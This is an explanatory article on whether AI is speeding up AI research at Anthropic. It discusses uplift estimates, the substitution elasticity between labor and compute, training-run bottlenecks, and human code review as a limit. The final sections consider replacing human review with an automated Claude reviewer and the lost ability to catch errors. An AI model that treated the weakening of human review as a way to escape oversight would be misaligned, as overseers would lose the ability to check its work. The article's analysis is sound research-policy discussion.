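Here U is researcher uplift and C is the increase in computing power. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times faster, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's research very roughly 1.6 times faster, which by the same formula corresponds to an uplift of about 2.4. That is close to Kwa's estimate from July and far below the 12 that employees reported in October.

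Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ between labor and computing power is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each lab's computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If labs buy far more chips per employee when chips get cheaper, labor and computing power are probably substitutes.

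The two models gave opposite results. The first assumes that researchers need computing power of any kind. Its estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Its estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

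The two models give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of computing and the second uses the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while frontier models come to need 100 times as much of it, that experiment costs ten times more. Over the period, labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. Under the first model, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as people do with substitutes. Under the second, they kept paying for something that had become expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

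The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The second model would also become less relevant if AI got better at using small experiments to predict large runs, because it would then need fewer large experiments.

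Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these results inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labor and computing power teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper way is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would hardly help but doubling both would double progress, the two are complements.

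The team also estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. By its rough calculation, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI became useful enough over that stretch to multiply researchers' output by four, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point was worth

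4^(1/16) − 1 = 9%

It was worth about 5 percent with Greenblatt's exponent, which allows for scarce chips. The team thinks the gain per point is rising, so the threshold may be near. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a note about the paper for METR (2026) that they didn't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

Some steps also take a long time however many chips or researchers a lab has, so replacing more engineers would not shorten them. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. If a lab needs six months to produce a new model and the final training run takes three of them, doing everything else instantly would only double its pace. The lab could avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, though nobody knows how much improvement that can bring.

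### Human review

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but according to Infobae it was not confident of this. Anthropic redacted the analysis, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A bottleneck can still slow a lab without stopping it, as human code review already does at Anthropic, which cites Amdahl's law to explain the slowdown.

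Suppose an engineer spends a tenth of her time reviewing her colleagues' code. If they start producing eight times as much and she reads it as carefully as before, review will take up 80 percent of her time. If they produce more than ten times as much, she can't keep up even if she does nothing else.

Review may also get harder. In their March paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in a system. They suggest that labs track how researchers divide their time. If the share spent checking AI's work keeps growing, review is probably becoming a tighter limit.

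A lab can relieve the human review bottleneck more easily than a chip shortage, because it decides how much review to require. Anthropic, for example, could let its automated Claude reviewer approve routine changes. People would no longer slow that step, whether or not Claude reviews code as well as they do. If Claude were worse, Anthropic might find out only months later, when a bug that a person would have caught ruined an expensive training run.
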